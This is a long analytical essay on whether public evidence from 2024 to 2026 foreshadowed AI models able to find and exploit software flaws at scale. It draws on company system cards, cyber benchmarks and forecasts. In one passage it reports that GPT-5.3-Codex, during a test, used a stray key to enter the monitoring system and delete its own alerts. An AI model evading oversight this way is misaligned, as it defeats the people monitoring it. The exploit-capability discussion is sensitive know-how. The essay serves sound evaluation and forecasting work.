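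Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the first half of 2025, set off the cyber alert. Gemini 3 Pro was over the threshold too when the company reported on it in November. The main test was a set of 50 challenges on single skills, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Twelve of them are hard. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller and earlier model, had solved none of the twelve, the Gemini 2.5 models solved six, and Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven. (In two cases it found an unintended shortcut, but the company's experts thought it could have managed without.)

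Google DeepMind had expected this test to become too easy and commissioned 13 harder challenges that each simulate a whole attack. The model has to scout the network, break in, map what is inside and break in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, so the company judged it to be below the critical level.

A reader could therefore choose between scores of 11 out of 12 and 0 out of 13. The first was near the test's maximum and the second was at the minimum, so neither could show how far the model was from a complete attack. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's next model was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro but still between the alert threshold and the critical level. The alert had been active for most of a year by then. It was correct, but it had been active for so long that it gave readers no indication of when to worry.

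OpenAI came closer to making a forecast. In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (18 November 2025), it judged its new coding model to be below its High threshold for cybersecurity capability, but expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025), it reported that its models' scores on capture-the-flag tasks had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" High.

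The notice is a weaker warning than the system card. Planning as though something could happen is a precaution that a company might take at odds of one in ten. The November sentence in the system card was a prediction, but it appeared in the introduction to a technical document about a programming tool, and the notice made the news instead.

The press then reworded the notice. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) called the risk likely. Reuters' *OpenAI warns upcoming AI models may pose “high” cybersecurity risk* (2025) used "may", and Coulton (2025), in a five-line item for Bloomberg, wrote that the company was "assuming" that new models can pose a high risk. Axios' wording was the closest to what OpenAI had predicted in November. Its article also noted that the company hadn't said when to expect the first High model, and quoted OpenAI's Fouad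 Matin. He thought that brute-force attacks by long-running models were a concern, but that any defended network would catch them "pretty easily", which might reasonably have reassured a security manager who read that far.

The notice also explained High in different words from the framework, describing models that could develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or give real help with complex, stealthy intrusions. The framework refers to "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" instead of zero-days. The notice is much easier to understand, and it is the plainest description OpenAI published before April of what Mythos Preview turned out to do.

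### The first model that OpenAI treated as High

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex 79 days later, on 5 February 2026, the same day that Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated the model as High in cybersecurity, a first for an OpenAI model. This was a precaution, since OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left out this uncertainty in a post on X, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

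OpenAI's studies of past attacks had suggested that severe harm takes three skills: finding advanced exploits, running an attack from beginning to end, and doing so consistently enough to repeat it without being caught. OpenAI tested for vulnerability and exploit skills with professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, for whole attacks with a simulated network called a cyber range, and for consistency with CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, which OpenAI considers necessary but not sufficient for a High capability rating.

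Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, also ran its own challenges. The table compares the new model with its predecessor on both companies' tests.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber range | 53% | 80% |
| CVE-Bench (web applications) | 87% | 90% |
| Irregular: attacks on simulated networks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 75% | 72% |
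| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |

The two models did equally well on the capture-the-flag tasks. Almost all the progress was in chaining steps together across a network. On Irregular's vulnerability challenges, which include writing exploits, the new model did slightly worse than the old one, and the general-purpose GPT-5.2 scored 80%, higher than both. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's harder multi-stage scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* described the model as strong on bounded, well-defined problems and weak at long-range planning.

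The best sign of progress on exploits came from one of the 15 cyber range scenarios. To complete it, GPT-5.3-Codex had to notice that a server was running an altered program, find a copy of the program, work out from the compiled code how it functioned, and take over the server. It did this without help, while earlier models had managed it only when OpenAI gave them the exact memory addresses they needed. In another scenario, the model tripped so many alarms that the simulation stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used the key to get into the monitoring system, and deleted the alerts. OpenAI had left the key there by mistake and later removed it, and the model never completed the scenario as intended.

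OpenAI published both episodes on the day of release, but deep in a document that most practitioners had no reason to open. The episodes are more alarming than any percentage in the table. Still, a practitioner who opened the document would have had to weigh one good exploit in one scenario against Irregular's flat scores.

### AI systems that found real flaws

Meanwhile, evidence was growing that AI could find vulnerabilities in widely used software. An early example came from Big Sleep, a collaboration between Google DeepMind and the vulnerability researchers of Google's Project Zero. In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep's AI agent had found a memory flaw in SQLite, a database engine built into most phones. The agent produced an input that crashed the program, which is some way short of an exploit, and the developers fixed the flaw before the faulty code reached an official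 release. Google described the work on the Project Zero blog, a site for vulnerability researchers that few bank executives would see. By August 2025 Google had reported a first batch of 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found in open-source software.

XBOW, a security company that later had early access to Mythos Preview, used its AI system to look for flaws through HackerOne, a website where companies pay outsiders to report them. In June 2025 the system reached the top of HackerOne's American ranking, ahead of every human. XBOW's staff checked the reports before submission, but the system had found the flaws and shown that they could be exploited. This is the clearest public case from 2025 of AI doing both on real targets. However, the targets were mostly web applications, where a single crafted request can be enough to expose a site's data. To exploit a memory flaw in a browser or an operating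 system, an attacker must usually get past several layers of protection.

The AI Cyber Challenge had the most controlled design. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the contest and held its final at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and the teams' systems had to find and repair them without human help. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 that nobody had planted. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) mentions that teams used large language models, including Claude, to search millions of lines of code. A team proved that a flaw was real by submitting an input that triggered it, and then tried to repair it. DARPA wanted better defence and did not ask for exploits, so the contest gave no evidence of whether the systems could have written them.

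### Anthropic's "inflection point"

*Building AI for cyber defenders*, published on 3 October 2025, was the broadest of Anthropic's early warnings. The company had tracked its models' hacking skills for several years and at first found them unimpressive. It now believed that AI's effect on cybersecurity had reached "an inflection point" and that progress from there "could become quite fast". Its reasons included DARPA's contest and criminals' use of Claude.

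Anthropic's own numbers came from testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-priced model. On Cybench, the set of professional hacking puzzles on which the AI Digest respondents had underestimated AI performance, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% given ten tries at each. Sonnet 3.7, released that February, had solved 35.9% under the same conditions. Anthropic left out three of the 40 puzzles because they were hard to set up. In one puzzle, the model had to extract malicious software from recorded network traffic and decrypt it. Claude took 38 minutes, while Anthropic estimated that a skilled person would need at least an hour.

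On CyberGym, which uses real open-source projects, Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of known vulnerabilities from a short description when each attempt could cost no more than $2. It also found new vulnerabilities in 5% of the projects, versus about 2% for Sonnet 4. Both of Sonnet 4.5's rates rose steeply when Anthropic paid for more attempts.

These results concern finding flaws and solving puzzles. Anthropic had trained the model to find and patch vulnerabilities, and wrote that it had "deliberately avoided enhancements that clearly favor offensive work", such as advanced exploitation. A reader might have inferred that Anthropic's models would stay weak at writing exploits as long as the company chose not to teach them. The post also promoted a new model, quoting satisfied customers and urging organisations to start experimenting with AI for defence, so readers could easily take its mention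 of an "inflection point" for advertising.

A smaller result that December did concern exploits. Anthropic tested AI agents on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, using contracts that thieves had robbed. In contracts robbed too recently for the models to have read about the thefts, two Claude models and GPT-5 found vulnerabilities worth a combined $4.6 million. Smart contracts are short, public programs, very different from a browser. But the result showed that models could turn flaws into theft, and Anthropic published it on its red team's website, where people in the field could find it.

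### The 500 flaws

The first plainly salient result came with the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. Axios reported this as an exclusive in *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, and Fortune (2026) followed a day later.

The set-up was much like the later one for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's red team supplied the usual tools, including debuggers and fuzzers (programs that feed software random input until something breaks), but no instructions on how to search. In GhostScript, which processes PDF files, the model tried fuzzing and reading the code directly, but found nothing. It then read the program's change history, found a flaw that way, and checked whether the same mistake occurred elsewhere.

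The team looked only for memory corruption, because a crash is easy to confirm. According to Cyber Security News, Claude removed duplicates and ranked the crashes, and then Anthropic's researchers validated each vulnerability and wrote the first patches by hand. They brought in outside researchers as the number of findings grew. A human had therefore confirmed each of the 500, but these people worked for or with Anthropic, and they confirmed only that the flaws were real, which is easier than agreeing on how much they mattered.

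Two weeks later, some people who maintain open-source software were unconvinced. Malcolm (2026) looked up the three flaws that Anthropic had named and posted his findings to a security mailing list as *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*. None of the flaws seemed to have a CVE number, the standard identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and the fixes for two of them were not yet in any released version. He wondered whether the maintainers disagreed with Anthropic about how serious the flaws were. Schwartz (2026) replied that the maintainers of OpenSC, which handles smart cards, had probably changed the code just to stop automated tools from complaining about it. He cited a comment in which the person who proposed the change called the old code "a magnet" for such tools.

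One irritable exchange about three flaws can't establish the value of the other 497, but it is relevant to who could find the evidence. Many security managers rely on scanning tools that look for CVE numbers, so they saw the headline but may not have seen the flaws that lacked a number.

The 500 flaws also did not settle whether the model could write exploits. Opus 4.6 wrote its own demonstration that the flaw in CGIF, a small program for GIF images, was real, but the demonstration was not an exploit. Logan Graham, the head of the red team, told Axios that he expected the models "to get much better still", but did not specify at which tasks.

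### Firefox, a month before the announcement

Anthropic addressed exploits directly on 6 March. Late in 2025 its red team had noticed that Opus 4.5 was close to solving all of CyberGym, so it chose a harder target, Firefox, one of the most thoroughly tested open-source programs in the world. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) first had Opus 4.6 look for known flaws in old versions. The model found a high share of them, but it might have read about them in training. They then had it look for flaws in the current version.

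Claude reported a serious memory flaw after twenty minutes. By the time the team had checked and submitted it, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Over two weeks it went through nearly 6,000 files, and the team sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla confirmed 22 vulnerabilities and rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it had fixed in all of 2025. This is better evidence than the 500 flaws, even though the number is far smaller, because the people who judged these flaws had to repair them and had no stake in making Claude look good.

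In the exploit test, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. To succeed, the model had to read and write a file on the target computer, as a real attacker would. Ben Asher and colleagues called the two exploits crude because they worked only in a test version of the browser that lacked some of its normal protections, most importantly the sandbox, which limits the damage when someone breaks in. Finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one.

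Given the rate of progress, Ben Asher and colleagues thought it "unlikely" that the gap between models' ability to find vulnerabilities and their ability to exploit them would last very long. They urged developers to use the time they had, and wrote that Anthropic would need to consider further safeguards if a future model closed that gap.

Anthropic had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for ten days when it published this. Two of the five authors, Nicholas Carlini and Newton Cheng, were also named first on the April assessment of that model. They may already have seen the gap closing, or they may only have been extending a trend, and an outside reader could not tell which. The sentence deserved about as much weight as OpenAI's "near future" if it was a guess based on the trend, and far more if it was a hint from people who had seen the next model.

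### How specific the warnings were

The companies were specific about what was coming. According to the Frontier Model Forum, nearly all of its members treated the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker. Meta's framework includes a level at which AI finds critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software and reliably exploits them before defenders can patch them. Someone who had read that page would have found little in the April announcement that was fundamentally new.

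The warnings were much less specific about how strong the next model would be. No company published an expected score for a model it had not yet released. The best public figure on browser exploits was Opus 4.6's two successes, and the best outside test of GPT-5.3-Codex showed no progress in that area. A careful reader of everything published by the end of March had good grounds to expect more exploits, but not ninety times as many.

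The signals were therefore only partly visible in advance. Anyone who looked could have learned that models were finding serious flaws in bulk and that the companies expected exploits to follow. They could not have learned how large the advance was, because the numbers that justified withholding a model were internal to Anthropic.

The warnings became more specific as the time left to act on them shrank. OpenAI's definition of Critical came almost a year before the announcement and gave no date. Anthropic's warning of an inflection point came six months before, and OpenAI's notice about zero-day exploits came four months before. The Firefox post, which dealt most directly with the gap that Mythos Preview closed, came 32 days before. Most of the industrial operators in the survey that IAPS cites would have needed longer than that to complete one round of patching.

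## From coding ability to hacking ability

A security manager who had never opened a system card could still have expected something like Mythos Preview from the news about AI programming tools. AI companies put great effort into models that write and repair software. To repair a program, a model must read unfamiliar code, work out why it goes wrong, run tests and keep at it for a long time. Breaking into the program takes much the same skills. A computer can check the result of either job, so a model can try many times and keep whatever works. If all this is true, a model that improves at coding also improves at hacking, even if its developer never wanted that.

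Two standard tests show how similar coding and hacking are. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug report and the project's code, and the model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. CyberGym gives the model a description of a known vulnerability instead of a bug report, and the model has to produce an input that crashes the program. In both tests, the model first has to find the faulty lines and understand what they do.

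### A forecast from the week before

Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living, made this argument in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* on 30 March 2026, eight days before the announcement. He predicted that coding agents, AI models that run programs and edit files on their own, would transform exploit development "within the next few months", and that the improvement would be a "step function". He expected much of the important research, perhaps most of it, to consist of pointing an agent at a program's source code and typing "find me zero days".

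Ptacek argued that a model has already absorbed vast amounts of source code and every documented class of bug before anyone gives it a task. To find a vulnerability, it matches code against those classes and works out whether an attacker can reach the faulty line. An exploit either works or fails, so the agent can test each attempt, and it can keep going through work that would bore a person.

He thought a shortage of experts had protected most software until now. Elite exploit developers learned obscure details, such as how browsers lay out fonts in memory, because browsers were valuable targets. Few of them would spend months on a router or a hospital's printer. If agents make such expertise widely available, attackers can target everything, including machines that someone has to update in person.

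Much of Ptacek's evidence came from Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic's red team, who told him how the team had found its 500 flaws with Opus 4.6. A short script ran much the same file-by-file search the team later used with Mythos Preview, and Claude then checked its own reports. Ptacek put the success rate of the whole process at almost 100%.

Ptacek was not quite an outsider. Anthropic had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for about five weeks when he published his post, and *Fortune* had reported the leak four days earlier. Willison (2026) notes that a podcast interview with Carlini partly inspired the post. But Ptacek mentions neither Mythos nor the leak, and a reader could have built the same argument from what Anthropic had published about Opus 4.6, though his confidence about the timing is harder to explain by the argument alone.

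The veteran researchers Ptacek consulted all agreed with the direction of his forecast. One expected layered defences, such as sandboxes, to keep exploits difficult even once flaws became easy to find. That expectation was partly right. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview chained four browser vulnerabilities into an exploit that escaped two layers of sandboxing, but *ExploitGym* (2026) found that switching on standard defences still cuts success rates substantially.

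Another researcher doubted that agents could reinvent the many techniques that experts have never written down. But Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview carried out a plan for exploiting a Chrome flaw that had no published description. Seunghyun Lee, who co-created ExploitBench, had privately discussed the plan with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

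### Checks, retries and tools

Computers can check some kinds of hacking very reliably. Anthropic's red team ran programs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program accesses memory it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 of the Firefox reports they sent to Mozilla described real bugs. ExploitBench scores exploits automatically. It compares the flawed program with the repaired one and repeats the more advanced attacks with the memory rearranged, so that a lucky guess fails. Flaws in a program's logic are harder to check because someone has to decide what the program was supposed to allow.

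Retrying is worthwhile when results are easy to check. Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.9% on CyberGym under a $2 spending limit, and 66.7% when Anthropic removed the limit and allowed thirty attempts, at about $45 per task. With thirty attempts, the model also found new flaws in about a third of the projects, up from 5%.

Models also hack much better with software that lets them use tools and act for long periods. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) finds that, across several sets of hacking puzzles, adding such software helped more than moving to the next generation of model. AI companies developed this software largely to sell to programmers. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview ran inside Claude Code and GPT-5.5 inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's equivalent. With standard defences off, they exploited 157 and 120 of the 898 vulnerabilities. The software isn't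 enough on its own, since Opus 4.6 also ran inside Claude Code and exploited only 15.

### Coding scores and hacking scores

AI companies seem to train their models especially hard for software work, though the public evidence is indirect. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) analysed how 179 models scored on 38 tests. They model each score as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's overall capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicted. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more heavily for code.

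By late 2025, anyone could have checked whether coding and hacking scores rose together. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published both as percentages in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (coding) | CVE-Bench (hacking web applications) | Cybench (hacking puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 46.9 |
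| GPT-5 | 63.0 | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.2 | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 54.8 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 44.6 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| gpt-oss | 42.6 | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

The coding scores have a correlation of 0.88 with CVE-Bench and 0.74 with Cybench, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. However, these figures come from only seven models, and the Cybench correlation falls to 0.45 without DeepSeek R1, which came last on all three tests. Opus 4 and GPT-5 were less than four points apart on coding and about one point apart on CVE-Bench, but 27 points apart on Cybench.

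The correlation may also exist because newer models are better at everything. Ho and colleagues give each model a single capability number, and their formula still explained 71% of the variation on average on tests with more than 25 results. Perhaps rising mathematics scores would have been as good a warning as rising coding scores. CAISI's figures offer a little evidence against this. MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, correlates only 0.57 with CVE-Bench and 0.27 with Cybench. But all seven models scored between 85% and 91% on MMLU-Pro, so it barely distinguished between them.

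Research on smaller models suggested the opposite. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) tested a model trained specifically for software engineering, and it did worse on every set of hacking puzzles than a general-purpose model of the same size. *CyberGym* (2025), which introduced the test of that name, reports similar trouble and suggests a reason. Repairs in SWE-bench often change a few lines in one place, while reproducing a vulnerability requires reasoning about the whole project. A careful reader in the summer of 2025 could have concluded that coding skill does not transfer to hacking.

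The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a milder case. Code World Model, Meta's coding-focused model, solved 25% of Cybench, and comparable models solved between 17% and 27%. But these were all fairly small models, and the two from 2025 had received narrow extra training, whereas frontier companies were improving code, reasoning and autonomy together.

### By-product or deliberate training

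Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview's hacking ability was much the same as Ptacek's. Carlini and colleagues wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which had also made the model better at patching. They argued that writing exploits is mostly mechanical because most exploits combine techniques that experts already understand.

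Only Anthropic knows what went into the model's training, so its account is the best available evidence. But "explicitly" does not rule out training on related skills. In October 2025 the company wrote that Claude's hacking skills had been by-products of building a useful assistant, and that it no longer wanted to rely on general progress to help defenders. It had therefore assigned researchers to improve Sonnet 4.5's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities.

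This seems to have worked. Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat Opus 4.1, Anthropic's more expensive frontier model from two months earlier, at finding flaws in code. On Cybench it was more likely to solve a puzzle in one attempt than Opus 4.1 was in ten. Anyone who extended the trend in Claude's hacking scores into 2026 was therefore projecting from a mixture of general progress and deliberate work, although that work had left out advanced exploitation. The company's April statement leaves open whether Mythos Preview received similar defensive training.

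Training a model to hack does not always achieve much. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. To see what an attacker could do with it, the company trained a version specifically for hacking. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that this version did about as well as o3, one of OpenAI's general-purpose models, and stayed below the High threshold for cybersecurity. Six months later, GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in that category.

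### Moonshot's two models

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is the best counterexample among large models. Moonshot AI advertises in *Kimi K3* that the model can work through long programming sessions across massive codebases with little human supervision. But UK AISI and CAISI report in their joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 scored only 32% on ExploitBench. It gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. The leading American models averaged a score of 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

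The Decoder suggests that distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, may explain the gap. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn to program but learn little about writing exploits. If this is what happened, a company can copy coding ability without the hacking ability that usually comes with it. But K3 may instead have been weaker than its standard test scores suggested.

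Whatever the cause, the weakness did not last. In October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more training. To limit misuse, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. It also trained a version without those cuts and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks, while the uncut version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5% and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

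About five-sixths of the improvement over K3 therefore remained after the removal. But the removal also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which matters more to an attacker who has only one chance than to one who can keep trying.

This is the closest thing to an experiment on whether hacking ability comes as a by-product, and it mostly supports Ptacek. But K3.1 Pro started from K3, whose training data presumably included plenty about attacks. A model can apparently get much better at exploits with little new material about them, but a model that had never seen any such material might not. The result also came six months too late to help anyone predict Mythos Preview.

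### Why few people made the connection

Some people connected coding with hacking long before Ptacek did. Scott Alexander expected hacking to be the first AI danger to scare people, partly because models were improving fastest at code. Anthropic wrote in October 2025 that Claude "develops cyber-related skills as it generally improves".

Most people at banks and hospitals probably had not, most likely because the two halves of the argument reached different readers. Coding scores appeared in product launches aimed at companies that buy programming tools, while news about AI and hacking went to security staff. Nobody seems to have measured who read what, so this explanation is partly a guess.

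Technical documents also treated coding and hacking separately. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) introduces a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba and puts its cybersecurity tests in an appendix. Those tests cover analysing threat reports, detecting flaws and writing secure code. *TOSSS* (2026), which tests whether models choose secure code, found that models optimised for coding were not necessarily good at this. A security manager who followed such tests might have found them reassuring, although choosing secure code is a different skill from exploiting insecure code.

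The names of the tests also made their relevance to security easy to miss. The "SWE" in SWE-bench stands for software engineering, so a security manager who read that a model had scored 80.9% on it would have thought the news was for her company's developers. She might have been more interested if the name had reflected that the test involves finding the faulty lines in a large program.

Practitioners who had tried AI themselves often remembered it performing badly. A couple of years before replying to Ptacek in *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked; It's Burned Beyond Recognition*, the security blogger Jericho had asked ChatGPT to find a simple class of flaw in a project. It invented every vulnerability it reported, and even some of the files. Open-source developers had complained for 18 months about a flood of worthless AI-written reports, and Ptacek concedes that they were right. People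 remember an old trial better than a benchmark score, even though the trial is poor evidence about a model from 2026.

### A direction without a date

Someone who accepted the whole argument in January 2026 would have expected AI to get better at writing exploits. They could not have calculated when or by how much, because gains in coding don't produce gains in hacking at a fixed rate. *ExploitBench* (2026) shows how uneven progress can be. Gemini 3.1 Pro got as far as manipulating memory inside the V8 sandbox on 16 of the 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 did so on 13. GPT-5.5 was the only publicly available model to get further, and only on a few flaws. Mythos Preview reached the final stage on 18.

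Coding scores can be a poor guide even to general software ability. When Ho and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified on its own to predict METR's time horizons, the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. The trend in hacking scores was more useful, but Epoch AI's version of it would have predicted that a model as good as Mythos Preview would arrive around November.

In his reply, Jericho expected everyone to agree with Ptacek about the direction, and thought the open question was "how fast". He wrote that it remained to be seen whether AI could produce the sort of zero-day that sells for a million dollars or more. He counted 69 days since 26 January, which dates the post to about 5 April, two days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

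## Signal, noise and hindsight

By early April 2026, a practitioner could have read Ptacek's forecast and Anthropic's reports on Opus 4.6. They had also read years of claims about AI and hacking, many of them exaggerated or false. The second premise of the negligence charge, that the evidence was diagnostic, depends on whether a reader at the time could tell the good warnings from the bad ones.

### Pearl Harbor

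Historians of military surprise have studied this problem the longest. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, asked how the Japanese attack on Hawaii could surprise a government that was reading Japan's diplomatic messages and expecting war. She used "signal" to mean evidence that points to a particular danger, and "noise" to mean everything that competes with it, including irrelevant or misleading evidence. She concluded that the Americans had plenty of relevant evidence but far more irrelevant evidence, and that the signals became clear only after the attack showed which ones mattered.

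In one of her examples, the destroyer *Ward* sank a small Japanese submarine outside the harbour on 7 December 1941, more than an hour before the planes arrived. Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, heard about it by telephone and waited for confirmation because he had received many false submarine reports in the preceding months.

But this report differed from the usual ones. The *Ward*'s captain first radioed that he had dropped depth charges, which ships also did when chasing an echo. Minutes later he sent a second message, adding that he had "fired upon" the submarine, which a gun crew could do only if it saw the target.

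The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that nobody can wholly prevent intelligence failures. The evidence is usually ambiguous, leaders interpret it according to what they already believe, and each remedy does some harm. If an intelligence agency warns more readily, it misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, and commanders learn to ignore it. If it appoints a devil's advocate to challenge every consensus, people soon treat the objections as a ritual. Betts thought that reforms could improve the overall record but would not prevent every disaster, so he recommended "tolerance for disaster".

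If Betts is right, one bad surprise is weak evidence of negligence. Anyone judging the practitioners of 2026 would also have to count the false alarms they were right to ignore.

### How much a report should change your mind

A likelihood ratio expresses how diagnostic a piece of evidence is. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. To update a belief, you multiply the odds by this ratio:

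odds after = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

Suppose that in January 2026 a security manager thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a model will be writing browser exploits by the summer. She then reads a report that is three times as likely to appear if the prediction is true as if it is false. The odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. If she reads two more reports of the same strength, and all three are independent, the odds become 27 to 9, or 75%.

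Suppose instead that the second and third reports are news stories about the first. They would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so each has a ratio of 1 and she should stay at 25%. In general, she has to judge the ratio for each new report in light of the reports she has already read. If the two stories each added a little independent checking, worth a ratio of 1.5, she would end at 43%.

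The difference can change what she should do. An emergency patching programme that costs $1 million and saves $2 million if the model arrives would be worth starting only if she puts the chance of arrival above 50%. She would spend the money too early if she mistook one source for three, and wait too long if she made the opposite mistake.

Both mistakes were easy to make. Axios, Reuters and Bloomberg all covered OpenAI's December notice about high cybersecurity risk, but OpenAI was the only source for all three. Sceptics double-counted too. Newport (2026), in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, cited the chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as saying that small models had recovered much of Mythos Preview's analysis. He then added Fort's experiment with small models and Schneier's verdict as further findings. A commenter pointed out that the Hugging Face chief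 was only quoting Fort's experiment. Schneier had mostly relied on it as well.

Newport also noted that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a well-known security test, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6, and called this solid incremental progress. But Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview to have essentially saturated the test, so the modest gap in scores is weak evidence that the advance was modest.

### Earlier alarms

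The false alarm people mentioned most often was about GPT-2. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 but released only a small version, citing the risk of fake news, impersonation and spam. The press reported that the model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full one in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was one of the researchers behind GPT-2, so a practitioner who heard in 2026 that his company was withholding a model could reasonably feel they had heard this before.

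OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. It correctly predicted that machines would one day produce misleading text in bulk, as open-source developers later found out. But it was years too early, and anyone who had spent money on defences in 2019 would have gained little from them.

Other claims were true but sounded bigger than they were. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu, Gupta and Kang reported that GPT-4 had exploited 87% of a set of 15 known vulnerabilities when given their descriptions, and 7% without them. Newport, who credits the study to IBM, offers it as evidence that Mythos Preview's abilities were years old. It is better evidence that headlines about AI and hacking had sounded alarming for years, regardless of what the models could do.

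Some claims turned out to be poorly supported. In 2025 researchers at MIT's business school and Safe Security, a company that sells risk-management software, published a working paper that attributed 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others objected that it listed nearly every major ransomware gang as an AI user without evidence, and MIT withdrew it.

Practitioners also remembered real dangers that had passed. Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, recalls the years when criminals could cheaply rent Blackhole, a ready-made kit of browser exploits. Each such period felt unprecedented at the time, but eased when software makers changed the underlying technology, for example by removing the browser plug-ins that the kits attacked.

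### What happened at curl

The maintainers of curl had an unusually close view of both signal and noise. Curl is a data-transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations on phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has blogged about AI-written bug reports since they began to arrive, and his posts are one of the best dated records available.

curl started paying rewards for vulnerability reports in 2019. Bad reports had always come in, but the team could spot them quickly. Stenberg described in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (January 2024) how chatbots changed that. On 28 December 2023 a user with a decent reputation reported a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets data spill past the memory set aside for it. The report was in good English and included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes and couldn't find the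 flaw. He asked where it was, received more invented details, and closed the report that afternoon. He noticed that polish made a false report more expensive, because someone had to read further before they could throw it away.

In May 2025, according to Willison, Stenberg had not yet seen a valid report made with AI help. By July, he wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), obvious AI junk made up about a fifth of submissions. Each report took three or four of the security team's seven members between half an hour and three hours each. Eight reports had arrived in the previous week, which meant at least 12 hours of work in total, and some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

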